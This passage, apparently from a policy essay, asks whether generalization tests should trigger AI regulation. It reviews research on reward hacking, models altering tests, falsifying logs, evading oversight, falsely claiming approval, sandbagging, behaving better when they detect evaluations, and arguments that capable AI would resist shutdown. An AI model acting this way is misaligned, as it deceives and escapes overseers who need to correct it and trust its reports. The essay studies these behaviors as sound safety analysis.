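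It isn't clear that filtering gets weaker as models get larger. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) studied filtering individual tokens instead of whole documents. *DETER* (2026), a paper on a related defense, reports that Rathi and Radford found this method "strengthens with scale". According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), filtering also seems to work better for broad areas of knowledge than for narrower behaviors. A developer could probably withhold most of virology more reliably than a tendency to deceive.

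Withheld knowledge is a rare case in which a developer can build a good OOD test, because it knows what it removed. Suppose a filtered model scores 30% on four-option questions about the withheld material when it has to answer at once. If it knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest, then:

0.30 = k + (1 − k) × 0.25

k = (0.30 − 0.25) ÷ (1 − 0.25) = 0.07

Suppose the same model scores 55% when it can reason for an hour without a search tool. The same formula now gives k = 0.40, so the model has worked out about a third of the withheld answers by reasoning. This would be strong evidence that filtering no longer protects anyone.

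Such a test is a capability test on a dangerous topic that gives the model plenty of time to reason. A high score on unrelated puzzles would only be a reason to run it again. Prompting a retest is still one of the better uses for evidence of generalization, since a developer might otherwise assume that a filter that worked on last year's model will keep working.

### Old knowledge in more hands

A model that only repeats its training data can't give anyone knowledge that nobody already has. If the worst dangers are new ones, such as a weapon nobody has a defense against, skill that generalizes is more worrying than memorized skill.

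But methods for doing great harm are already known, and one of the main protections is that few people have the skills to use them. If a model raised the number of people who could carry out some attack from 10,000 to a million, it would multiply the possible attackers by 100 without discovering anything new.

It is uncertain whether models do this for biology. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave biology novices hard problems from eight benchmarks to solve on a computer. Some could use only the internet, while others could also use leading 2025 models, such as o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores.

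The comparison with experts favors the novices, who had ample time, while the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question. The groups were also small, with only ten people for the written and multiple-choice tasks and 47 for the programming tasks. Still, a fourfold improvement is large. The models had the knowledge, since they often scored higher alone than when novices used them, and most participants reported little difficulty getting past the safeguards.

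The results in a real laboratory were much weaker. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an eight-week trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. They worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a type of virus common in gene therapy. Half had only the internet, and the rest also had leading models without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions.

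Four of the 77 people with models completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without. So few people finished that the trial could not rule out that the models more than doubled the success rate, or that they cut it by three quarters. People with models got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. In a later analysis that combined all the tasks, models made success on a typical task an estimated 1.4 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

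The trial used models from mid-2025, so it is weak evidence of how much help the models of late 2026 would give. Its details also give some reason to doubt that memorized knowledge is enough for known threats. Participants got useful step-by-step instructions for growing cells, a routine procedure that many people have described. The models did worse at molecular cloning, where they had to analyze particular sequences and choose materials to match, and they often made mistakes. Carrying out a known procedure can still require solving problems that no manual covers. A model that generalizes better might therefore help novices more, even with a threat that is decades old.

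Still, a regulator who waited for strong generalization would have missed the fourfold improvement on computer-based tasks. Testing what novices can do with the model measures this danger much more directly.

Narrow biological design models are a clearer counterexample. A system that designs proteins or DNA may be unable to use ordinary language. It can't play ARC Prize's games or add in an invented notation, so it would score zero on a general test of unfamiliar problems, however hazardous its designs were.

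Ordinary compute thresholds miss these models too. Evo 2, a DNA model that the Arc Institute and its partners released in 2025, has 40 billion parameters and learned from about 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. By the usual formula, it took about 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations to train, less than a quarter of the EU's cut-off. To cover such models, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set a separate threshold of 10²³ operations, a thousandth of its general one, for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

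Generalization within biology matters for models like Evo 2. Its developers trained it without the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants, and reported that it predicted those genomes poorly. A future model that predicted them well despite the same omission would deserve attention. Detecting that ability would require a test on viruses rather than puzzles.

### When ordinary scores predict unfamiliar ones

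Even where generalization is dangerous, regulators may not need a separate test for it. If models that do well on familiar problems reliably do well on unfamiliar ones, regulators can use ordinary benchmark scores instead.

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found that image models often behave this way. They trained many models on the same pictures, tested each on held-out pictures from the same source and on pictures from a different one, and plotted the two scores against each other. For example, they tested animal-recognition models on wildlife photographs from cameras in new locations. They tested more than 3,000 models in all, from simple statistical methods to large neural networks.

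The points fell close to a straight line once they had put both scores through a probit transform:

probit(OOD accuracy) ≈ a × probit(ordinary accuracy) + b

The probit converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 98% becomes about 2. This stretches the scale near 100%, where each extra point is harder to gain. The numbers a and b describe the line for a particular pair of data sets. If a is 1 and b is −0.5, a model with 84% ordinary accuracy should get about 69% of the unfamiliar pictures right, and one with 98% should get about 93%.

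In nine of the ten main comparisons, the line explained at least 94% of the variation between models. The fit hardly changed when Miller and colleagues varied model size, training time or the amount of training data. With a line like the one in the example, a cut-off of 69% on unfamiliar pictures would catch almost exactly the same models as a cut-off of 84% on ordinary ones, so the OOD test would add almost nothing to the rule.

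Miller and colleagues also found exceptions. One task was to detect tumors in tissue images from a hospital whose slides were not in the training data. Models that were right 95% of the time on images from familiar hospitals were right anywhere from about 50% of the time, which is no better than guessing, to 95% at the new one. Their scores on familiar hospitals therefore gave almost no indication of which models would do well at the new one. In the wildlife task, models that had first trained on a large, general image collection followed a different line from models that hadn't. Each company trains its language models on different data, so a line fitted to one company's models may not apply to another's.

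Averages may hide other exceptions. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared the accuracy of 1,800 models at detecting signs of disease in chest X-rays from familiar hospitals with their accuracy on 71,433 images from a new one. The correlation was 0.86, so models that did better at the familiar hospitals usually did better at the new one. But on 55,000 of the new hospital's images the correlation was −0.60, meaning the models that were more accurate at the familiar hospitals tended to be less accurate on these images.

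A relationship can reverse on three quarters of the images and still be positive overall. Suppose 77% of patients belong to one group, for which model A is right 80% of the time and model B 82%. For the other 23%, A is right 90% of the time and B only 60%. A's overall accuracy is then 82% and B's is 77%, even though B is better on the larger group, because the models differ much more on the smaller one.

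Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues found the 55,000 images with an algorithm that searched for a negative correlation, so the result looks less natural than a failure at a particular hospital would. Several checks suggest that it isn't just an artifact of the search. They selected the images with one set of models and confirmed the pattern on others, and random selections of images kept the positive correlation. The images they found were also more likely to come from patients with certain conditions of the lung's lining.

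A model can fail this way because it has learned a shortcut. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model that was supposed to recognize collapsed lungs. Many of the training images showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after making the diagnosis. A model that looks for the tube does well on such images but may miss undiagnosed patients, who most need help.

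Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that most popular OOD benchmarks never expose shortcuts like this. If the tube appears as often in the new hospital's images as in the old one's, a model that relies on it does equally well at both. They show that a test that can expose a harmful shortcut should not produce a strong positive line. The line may therefore partly reflect researchers' choice of tests. Ordinary scores may still predict performance on shifts that leave the shortcuts intact.

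Much less is known about language models. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues found a negative correlation on about half of a set of online comments that models classified as toxic or not, but their text models were no newer than GPT-2, from 2019. None of these experiments covered hacking, biological weapons or anything else a safety threshold is likely to concern.

Ordinary benchmark results provide the best evidence that a generalization test would be redundant for large language models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gave each model a single capability score and found that it predicted most benchmark results well, with some exceptions for specialized models. It cites a related analysis in which two factors explained most of the differences in results. One was roughly general capability, and the other was a tendency, common among Claude models, to be strong at programming but weak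 at vision and mathematics. If unfamiliar tasks follow the same pattern, existing capability scores already measure much of what a generalization test would.

A separate generalization test would still help if models had a general ability to handle unfamiliar inputs and ordinary scores didn't capture it. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) looked for such an ability. They fine-tuned two families of open models, with up to 32 billion parameters, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. During training, they tested each model on familiar examples and on seven unfamiliar sets. They used the familiar score to predict each unfamiliar score, then checked whether a model that beat its prediction on one unfamiliar set also did so on the others.

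Boglioni and colleagues found that a model that does better than predicted on one OOD test won't necessarily do so on another, so one good result can't stand in for many tests. The predictions are based on the model's score on familiar data. For example, if that score predicts 70% on one unfamiliar set and 60% on another, a model that gets 75% and 65% is five points above both predictions. For some pairs of tests, scores above prediction on one tended to come with scores above prediction on the other. For other pairs they tended to come with scores below prediction, and the same pair could behave differently from one model to the next. Larger models were no more consistent. One of them, OPT 30B, got 86.0% on one unfamiliar set and 49.7% on another, where guessing would give 50%.

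The experiment covers one kind of task and fairly old models, and Boglioni and colleagues couldn't rule out that the models had seen some of the test data in pretraining. Still, the result is a serious problem for any rule based on a single generalization score. The part of the score that carries over to other tasks may be mostly ordinary capability, which a capability index already measures, and the rest may be of little use for predicting performance on other tasks. A regulator concerned about hacking would do better to use several hacking tests that are unfamiliar to the model than a general test of novelty.

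### Systems that generalize badly

A system that fails on unfamiliar cases can kill people when used for critical work. MIT IMES's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* reports that some of the best chest X-ray models at one hospital were the worst for up to 75% of patients at another. A hospital that bought a model just because it scored highest elsewhere could therefore make care worse for most of its patients.

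One trigger can't sensibly cover both unreliable systems and dangerously capable ones. Suppose a law imposed strict duties on any model that scored above 80% on an OOD test, because it might have dangerous abilities, and on any model that scored below 95%, because it might be unreliable. Every score would meet at least one condition, so the law would apply to every model and the test would serve no purpose. Raising the first cut-off above the second would exempt models that scored between them, but those models wouldn't necessarily be safe, because a model might be able to hack a power station even if it were too unreliable to be trusted with critical work.

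The two problems also call for different duties. An unreliable tumor detector harms nobody until a hospital relies on it, so it would help patients to allow its use only in hospitals where someone has tested it. Protecting its weights from theft wouldn't help a patient whose tumor it misses. If a model is capable enough to design weapons, however, the company has to secure it before anyone uses it, because rules about where it may be used wouldn't stop someone who had stolen it.

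Limits on use therefore suit poor generalization better. A hospital could test a detector on its own recent patients, report results separately for patients with different conditions, and have a doctor read any scan unlike those in the test. The required accuracy should depend on the job. A model that is right 90% of the time may be accurate enough to decide which scans a doctor reads first, but not which scans no doctor reads. The EU's AI Act already makes a similar division, with one set of duties for the most capable general-purpose models and another for high-risk uses such as some medical devices.

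### Which dangers the test would catch

The table assumes a threshold based on a general test of unfamiliar problems, such as ARC Prize's games, with no separate test for each danger.

| Danger | When the test would catch it | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Serious abilities that nobody listed | Possibly early | Good problem solvers are likelier to have them, but the test can't identify them |
| Working out facts that the developer withheld | Possibly early | The same ability may help with both, but only a test on the withheld facts can confirm it |
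| Finding new ways to attack computers | Around the time it arrives | The one good example is GPT-6 Astra |
| Helping novices with known biological threats | Late | Models can pass on existing knowledge before they handle novelty well |
| Hazardous designs from a narrow biological model | Never | The model can't take the test |
| Failures of an unreliable system in critical work | Never | The system scores low |

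Generalization scores can reveal danger too late. The best-documented case is an experiment in which models from 2025 made novices four times as accurate. GPT-5.5, a newer model, still scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 in spring 2026. Even if ARC-AGI-3 had existed in 2025, a threshold of 50%, or even 1%, would almost certainly have missed the models in the experiment. Astra, the first model known to pass 50%, did so more than a year later.

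The timing was much better for hacking. Astra's results on the games came out in September 2026, the same month OpenAI published its conclusion that Astra was Critical for cyberattacks. This is only one case, and both abilities may have improved because the model was better at everything. OpenAI had also tightened its safeguards in August because of its own doubts. A compute threshold would have given even earlier notice if Astra's training run was large enough to cross it.

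Generalization therefore tracks some dangers more closely than compute does, but usually later, and it tracks known dangers less closely than direct tests do. It is most useful for prompting a wider search for dangers in a model that has passed the existing tests. A regulator shouldn't skip those tests because a model scores low on generalization, given how much the 2025 models helped novices.

Tests of ability cannot show whether a capable model will choose to do harm. *PropensityBench* (2025) measured how readily models took unsafe actions and found this largely unrelated to their general capability. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the most capable models in the comparison, had one of the highest rates of unsafe actions. Claude Sonnet 4, also highly capable, had a much lower rate than most models of similar or greater ability.

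## Does safe behavior carry over to new situations as well as ability does?

A rule based on the gap between a model's abilities and its safe behavior makes most sense if abilities usually carry over to new situations better than safe behavior does. It isn't obvious that they would, because developers train both in much the same way, by rewarding good responses in a limited set of situations.

### The sharp left turn

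AI researchers call a model aligned if it pursues the goals its developers intended. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Nate Soares argues that abilities generalize further than alignment. He predicts that some AI will eventually generalize well enough to master fields such as physics and bioengineering, probably without training for its most skilled feats. He thinks abilities generalize this way because AI systems can learn the same lessons about how to think accurately from many different tasks, so they tend toward good reasoning from many starting points.

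Nothing similar draws a system toward particular goals, because it can reason equally well in pursuit of almost anything. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a long review of the debate, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's version of this point. Reality "hits back" when a model makes a wrong prediction, so training corrects the error. But training doesn't correct a goal that produces the right behavior in every training situation and the wrong behavior elsewhere.

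Soares also expects strong reasoning to undermine the restraints that developers add. Most goals are easier to achieve if nobody switches the system off. A system that learned to accept being shut down would therefore have a reason to resist shutdown once it could reason well enough to notice this. Soares uses the term "sharp left turn" for the moment when abilities improve suddenly and alignment fails to keep up.

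His main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favored people whose hunger and sexual desire led them to pass on their genes. People later became clever enough to understand genes, but they didn't adopt spreading them as a goal, and they use condoms to have sex without reproducing.

Critics first dispute the analogy between evolution and AI training. The review agrees with one of them, Quintin Pope, that the two are too different for evolution to teach many detailed lessons. It instead imagines a designer who gave people their drives 100,000 years ago, tested them in the Africa of that time, and then left. Ice cream, video games and birth control would surprise that designer. AI developers, though, can stay to watch and correct their systems as they run. Jacob Cannell and Katja Grace also doubt that evolution failed, since people haven't died out and most still want children.

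Beren Millidge, another critic, argues the opposite, that alignment probably generalizes further than ability. Knowing what people want is usually easier than knowing how to bring it about. Someone who doesn't know how to make a super-plague can still oppose making one. A model could likewise learn what people would think of actions that nobody can yet take.

This is a good reply to the worry that a model will misunderstand its developers, but Soares has a slightly different worry. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* argues that neural networks are biased toward simple solutions, and that this bias helps "acting smart" generalize more than it helps "acting aligned". On this account, the model may know what people want and still not be motivated by it. The two sides also picture different systems, since optimists mostly have in mind an AI that people supervise at nearly every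 step, while pessimists imagine one that keeps discovering new options by itself.

It is hard to say what would settle the argument. Soares puts little weight on a model's good answers to moral questions, and expects scores on alignment tests to improve before the turn and create a false sense of security. He concedes that, inconveniently, skeptics will probably stay skeptical until it is too late. In 2026, AI proved famous conjectures without any obvious collapse in its behavior, but this doesn't settle the argument either, because writing a proof gives a system few new ways to act in the world. Experiments can at least test the milder claim that ability sometimes carries over when the intended goal doesn't.

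### A coin in the wrong place

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first demonstration, using a simple video game called CoinRun. The player starts at the left of each level and dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only thing that earns a reward. A program generates the levels, so an AI agent can't succeed by memorizing a few of them. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end.

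The researchers then moved the coin to random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles skillfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Going to the coin and going right had earned the same reward throughout training, and the agent had learned to go right.

Langosco and colleagues distinguish this from an ordinary failure of ability, in which the agent dies or gets stuck. Under their formal definition, an agent's goal has misgeneralized if it earns little reward in the new situation and, on average,

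p_agent(path) > p_device(path)

The path is the agent's sequence of states and actions. The left side is the probability of that path if the agent is pursuing some goal, and the right side is its probability if the agent is just a mechanism without one. An agent that runs straight past the coin to the far wall meets this condition, while one that jitters in a corner does not.

Other games produced similar results. An agent that had always found cheese in the top right corner of a maze still went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. Another agent learned to reach a yellow line, and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so it had apparently learned the color and not the shape. In a game that rewards opening chests with keys, an agent trained where keys were scarce kept collecting them where they were plentiful, even though the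 extra keys were useless.

This kind of failure requires both training varied enough to produce robust skill and a proxy, such as "go right", that matches the intended goal in training but not outside it. The first condition gives some support to a generalization threshold, because a system that generalizes poorly will simply fail in new situations rather than competently pursue the wrong goal.

Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behavior. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the CoinRun experiment and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level would follow a coin to any part of the level. But the researchers knew which two goals they needed to separate. Developers of a language model can't list every proxy for honesty or helpfulness. Small networks that play arcade games are also weak evidence of how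 a language model would behave.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Language models can also change in ways that seem unrelated to their training. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security holes without warning the user. The model then gave hostile answers to some questions unrelated to programming, and in some of them it said that AI should enslave people. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment. Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, reports misaligned behavior rates of about 20% for GPT-4o and about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1.

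When the training examples included a harmless reason for the insecure code, such as a class on computer security, the hostility largely disappeared. So the model seems to have learned something about what kind of assistant would write such code, as well as how to write it.

This differs from the coin experiment because the training rewarded bad behavior, which then spread. Good behavior learned on one task might also affect everything a model does, so the result doesn't show that safe behavior must stay limited to the task where it was learned.

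A model can pick up bad habits that nobody intended through reward hacking, which means earning a reward in a way the developers didn't want. For example, a programming model might alter the tests so that its faulty code passes. Anthropic reported in 2025 that reward hacking in production-style training can also lead to broader misalignment. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) also found that misalignment clearly increased as models began to hack, but not in models that never learned to hack.

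When a prompt during training described the hacking as compatible with good behavior, models that hacked ended up about as well aligned as models that never had. Researchers call this inoculation prompting. *Shallow Beliefs* tested whether training models on synthetic documents that taught the same idea would give the same protection. The models adopted the belief by every measure, stating it when asked, defending it in debate and approving of their own hacks, but it didn't protect them from broader misalignment. A regulator should therefore be wary of judging a model's values by interviewing it.

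OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) looked for emergent misalignment in a real training run, using the part of o3's training that aimed to improve its abilities, before any safety training. On some of the tests from Anthropic's study, the model showed no misaligned behavior. It had rarely succeeded at reward hacking, so the result fits the other studies. This suggests that training for ability doesn't spread bad behavior when developers leave few opportunities to cheat.

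Fixes for emergent misalignment may be less complete than they look. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that after common interventions, the misalignment can remain but appear only when the context contains certain triggers. A model might behave well on standard questions but badly when a prompt resembles its original training data, so a test without such prompts would miss the problem.

### When safe behavior does carry over

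In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported one of the clearest cases of safe behavior carrying over to new situations. They trained o3 to reason about written principles against covert actions, such as lying about its work or secretly sabotaging it. On a broad set of tests unlike the training tasks, its rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%.

Part of that improvement may have come from o3 recognizing the tests. Longterm Wiki reports that o3's awareness of being evaluated rose from 2.3% to 4.5% after the training. If both sets of figures cover the same tests, this increase could directly explain at most 2.2 of the 12.6 points. The effect could be larger if o3 often recognized a test without mentioning it.

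After incidents with a model that works for long periods, OpenAI paused internal use of it and built new tests from the failures it had observed. OpenAI found that improving the model's performance on these tests made its behavior safer in production. The tests copied the kind and length of work the model would do in production, so the safe behavior had less far to carry over than it would from a puzzle to a power station.

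Another OpenAI experiment, *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, tested alignment midtraining, an added training stage in which a model learns from documents meant to shape its behavior. This stage changed behavior on tests close to the training data but had little effect on more realistic tests with conversations and agents. On those, a model trained on documents about aligned AI scored about the same as one trained on documents about misaligned AI.

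Safe behavior seems to carry over best when training distinguishes the intended goal from its proxies, as in the levels with randomly placed coins, or when the model practices applying a principle instead of only reading about it. Training on situations that resemble real work also helps. Much the same is true of skills, which also depend heavily on practice. Nobody can assume from this evidence that safe behavior will carry over as well as ability does, particularly since few of these studies measured how well ability carried over to the same new situations. Nor does the evidence support a general law that ability always carries over further.

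### Safety tests are unfamiliar situations too

A safety test usually puts a model in an invented scenario and gives it a chance to misbehave. Moving from such tests to real use is itself a distribution shift, and current models can often distinguish the two.

*EvalDetectBench* (2026) tested whether 12 models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Four open models scored between 0.78 and 0.81, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This means they would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one about four times in five. The leading commercial models also scored well above chance.

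In METR's *Measuring alignment eval tells*, Girit, Hariharan and Shor (2026) had AI agents investigate 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests. They found that recent models are increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because the environment looks fake or the task is a honeypot, meaning a deliberate temptation to misbehave. This can be a bigger problem than recognizing tests in general, because a model could work normally on capability tests and behave safely only when its alignment was being tested. The measured gap between ability and safe behavior would then be smaller than the real one.

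Making tests more realistic only partly prevents models from recognizing them. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) built realistic test software. When the tasks came from real use, models could not reliably distinguish the tests from real use. But when asked, they could still identify alignment tests by what the task required.

Recognizing that a scenario is artificial matters only if it changes a model's behavior, and the evidence on this is mixed. Longterm Wiki reports that when Anthropic suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal features connected with fake or suspicious content in one experiment, misaligned behavior rose from 0% to between 1% and 9%. So the 0% rate had depended partly on the model detecting that the scenarios were artificial.

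In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) gave models a task with a tempting shortcut and sometimes added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behavior. The line cut Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34% to 7%, but cut that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. The work took a few days and used one obviously artificial task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

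Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found nearly the reverse in a larger comparison at OpenAI. They studied how agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six models behaved worse in tests than in comparable real situations. Telling an agent that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose substantially improved its behavior, and telling it the wrong purpose made its behavior substantially worse.

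These results may be compatible. The line peralice added mentioned behavior, so it also revealed the purpose of the test. A model that correctly guesses that a test measures honesty may act more honestly, while one that mistakes a test for a measure of persistence may push through a restriction it would otherwise respect. Test scores can therefore make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is.

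OpenAI also found that awareness of alignment tests can grow without training on them. During o3's ability training, the share of alignment tests in which the model mentioned being tested for alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%. One test strongly pushed the model toward a goal that honest records would have hindered. Late in that training, the model falsified logs in this test 95.2% of the time, compared with 0.7% for the released version. The share of runs in which it wrote about how the test might be graded or monitored also fell, from 54.9% to 2.7%. OpenAI can't yet tell whether the model learned to be honest for good reasons or just stopped writing such thoughts down.

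Companies have begun to publish figures on test awareness, but readers can't tell from them how much to adjust a safety score. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, notes that Anthropic found internal signs that test awareness shaped a choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic gave almost no estimate of whether this awareness made behavior better or worse, or by how much.

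The size of the effect could decide whether a gap threshold works at all. Let r be the share of alignment tests that a model recognizes. Then:

measured misbehavior = r × (rate when it recognizes the test) + (1 − r) × (rate when it doesn't)

Suppose a model misbehaves 20% of the time when it treats a situation as real and 2% of the time when it recognizes a test. If it recognizes half the tests, its measured rate is 11%. If its successor recognizes 90% of them and is otherwise identical, the measured rate falls to 3.8%. Misbehavior in real use hasn't changed, but a rule based on the measured gap would impose looser requirements.

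Some evaluators have already declined to draw conclusions from such tests. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator refused to issue an alignment assessment of a leading model because the model mentioned being tested so often. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that, partly for this reason, METR rated itself "Uncertain" about the claim that Claude Opus 4.6 could not hide misaligned goals. A model might also underperform on purpose in tests of ability, as IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* discusses. This would distort the ability half of the comparison.

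### What a gap threshold would have to measure

A model's ability and safe behavior can't be compared by scoring them on separate tests and subtracting one score from the other, because the two scores have no common scale. Scoring 90% on a set of puzzles and 90% on a set of refusals doesn't mean that a model's ability and safety are equal.

The coin experiment suggests that it is better to observe ability and safe behavior on the same tasks. In each attempt, the model fails, completes the task safely, or completes it in a way its developers prohibited, for example by disabling a monitor. The following invented figures show how an older and a newer model might do on 1,000 unfamiliar tasks.

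| Outcome | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Fails | 600 | 100 |
| Completes the task safely | 388 | 855 |
| Completes the task unsafely | 12 | 45 |
| Unsafe share of completed tasks | 3% | 5% |

If both models complete 1% of familiar tasks unsafely, the gap between familiar and unfamiliar tasks has widened from two percentage points to four. At the older model's 3% rate, the newer one would have had 27 unsafe completions because it finished more tasks. Greater ability therefore accounts for 15 of the 33 additional unsafe completions, and the other 18 come from safe behavior carrying over less well.

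Even 1,000 tasks are too few to be sure, because chance alone would produce a difference as large as that between 3% and 5% about one time in ten. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual standard of statistical significance, a tester would need about 1,500 completed tasks from each model. Someone would also have to write tasks that are unfamiliar to both models, which is difficult.

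Rare disasters are much harder to measure. If unsafe actions occur with probability p, the chance of seeing none in n independent attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

n ≈ 3 ÷ p

To be 95% confident that a model does something catastrophic less than once in 10,000 attempts, a tester would need about 30,000 attempts without a catastrophe. All of them would have to resemble the situations that matter, and the model would have to treat them as real.

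Data from real use avoids the problem of artificial scenarios. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) examined 8,600 sessions in which people used programming agents. Severe evasion of oversight and severe misrepresentation of success each occurred in around 2% of sessions. Some agents added code to a project without authorization or falsely claimed that a reviewer had approved it. With samples of this size, a company could easily notice if such behavior doubled from one model to the next. To test whether safe behavior carries over to new situations, it would also have to sort the sessions by how unfamiliar they were to the model. Zhang's figures aren't sorted this way.

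Testing a model in real use exposes people to it before anyone has the results. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* describes a compromise in which developers remove identifying details from past conversations and have the new model respond in place of the old one. Because the conversations are realistic, the model is less likely to detect that it is being tested. But the method can only replay situations that users have already created, and a more capable model may attract users who want it for other things.

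OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits that try to provoke bad behavior. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that outside evaluators working inside companies examine training runs and watch deployed models, since some problems may appear only in situations unlike the training data. The evaluators could also judge whether current alignment methods are likely to work on the next generation of models. Such an arrangement would give a regulator most of the data it needed for a gap threshold, if companies agreed on what counts as unsafe.

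### Is the gap a better trigger?

For some kinds of safe behavior, a gap threshold is practical now, and testers don't need a theory of the model's goals to apply it. To check whether refusals carry over to a rare language, for example, a tester could ask the same harmful and harmless questions in that language and in English. If the model answered nearly all the harmless questions correctly in both languages but refused far fewer of the harmful ones in the rare language, the developer would have a clear problem to fix.

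But the gap shouldn't be the only trigger. A model that behaves equally badly everywhere has no gap, so a rule would also need a minimum standard of safe behavior. A weak model can have a wide gap and still be unable to do much harm. As with any test of good behavior, developers could also improve the result by training on the test.

Results from today's models would look much the same whether Soares or Millidge is right. If safe behavior fails only after abilities leap ahead, as Soares argues, the gap will look small on every model before the one that fails, and a threshold based on the gap will take effect too late. If Millidge is right, the gap should stay small or shrink as models improve. Test awareness makes the two views even harder to tell apart, because it can shrink the measured gap without any improvement in real behavior.

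The measurements are therefore more useful for tightening requirements than for loosening them. If a model keeps its abilities in new situations but starts lying or evading oversight, a regulator has good reason to require stronger safeguards, whatever the cause. A small measured gap is much weaker evidence for loosening requirements, and it shouldn't exempt a highly capable model from any duty unless the evaluators can show that the model mistook their tests for real work.

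## How could a rule use evidence of generalization?

Good results on unfamiliar problems are a reason to examine a model more closely, but they don't show what to examine. The weight a rule can give them therefore depends on what it then requires of the developer. A regulator could make them the only trigger for strict duties, or one of several. It could also use them to widen the safety margin around a capability threshold, or simply as a reason to test the model again. The table gives one workable version of each option.

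| Role of the evidence | Who measures | When | What the developer must then do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sole trigger | The regulator, or an evaluator it appoints | At the end of training | Meet every strict duty |
| One of several triggers | An outside evaluator | During training and before release | Protect the weights, monitor use and pay for a wide search for dangers |
| Wider safety margin | The developer runs the usual capability test, and an outside evaluator runs an unfamiliar version | Whenever a capability test is due | Add the safeguards for that ability at a lower score |
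| Reason to test again | The developer, with an outside evaluator checking | For each new model, and after a big change to its tools | Repeat and extend the tests for dangerous abilities before release |

### From sole trigger to second look

A rule that used evidence of generalization as its only trigger would be easy to explain, but it would miss narrow biological design models and models that help novices with known threats. It would also take effect too late to protect the weights during training.

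These gaps matter less if compute and capability thresholds stay in force and the generalization test can only add models to the list. The EU could already do this, since the Commission can designate a model below its compute cut-off. But each added trigger brings more false alarms, so this approach suits only general duties like those in the table.

A rule could require a wider safety margin on a test for a particular danger when a model generalizes well. Suppose a model needs safeguards once it can score 60% on a hacking test. Testers seldom find everything a model can do, so the rule requires safeguards at 55%. The right margin depends on how far the score could rise later, as users find better tools and prompts. If past models typically gained 4 points after release, but those that did almost as well on unfamiliar networks as on familiar ones gained 12, the regulator could set a margin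 of 5 points for most models and 15 for those that generalize this well. The latter would then need safeguards at 45%. To set these margins, the regulator would have to retest old models with new tools and record how much their scores rose.

This approach would not change the biology safeguards when only hacking ability carries over to new problems, as happened with GPT-6 Astra. But it would not address a danger that has no capability test.

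Of the ways a rule could use evidence of generalization, requiring another round of testing can rest on the weakest evidence, because a false alarm leads only to some extra weeks of testing. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for smaller developers, offers a precedent. It starts with inexpensive tests and puts a threshold for general capability before the ones for hazardous abilities. The new round has to include new tests, because repeating the old ones may repeat their mistakes. The rule also needs a deadline and a consequence, or a developer could keep testing a model that it has already released.

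### What a missed model costs

Any rule that uses two tests has to specify what happens when they disagree. Suppose that 10 of 100 new models are dangerous. Test A uses unfamiliar problems, catches 90% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 30% of the safe ones. Test B looks for known dangerous abilities, catches 70% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones. Suppose also that the two tests make errors independently.

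If strict duties require a flag from both tests, then:

dangerous models missed = 10 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.7) = 3.7

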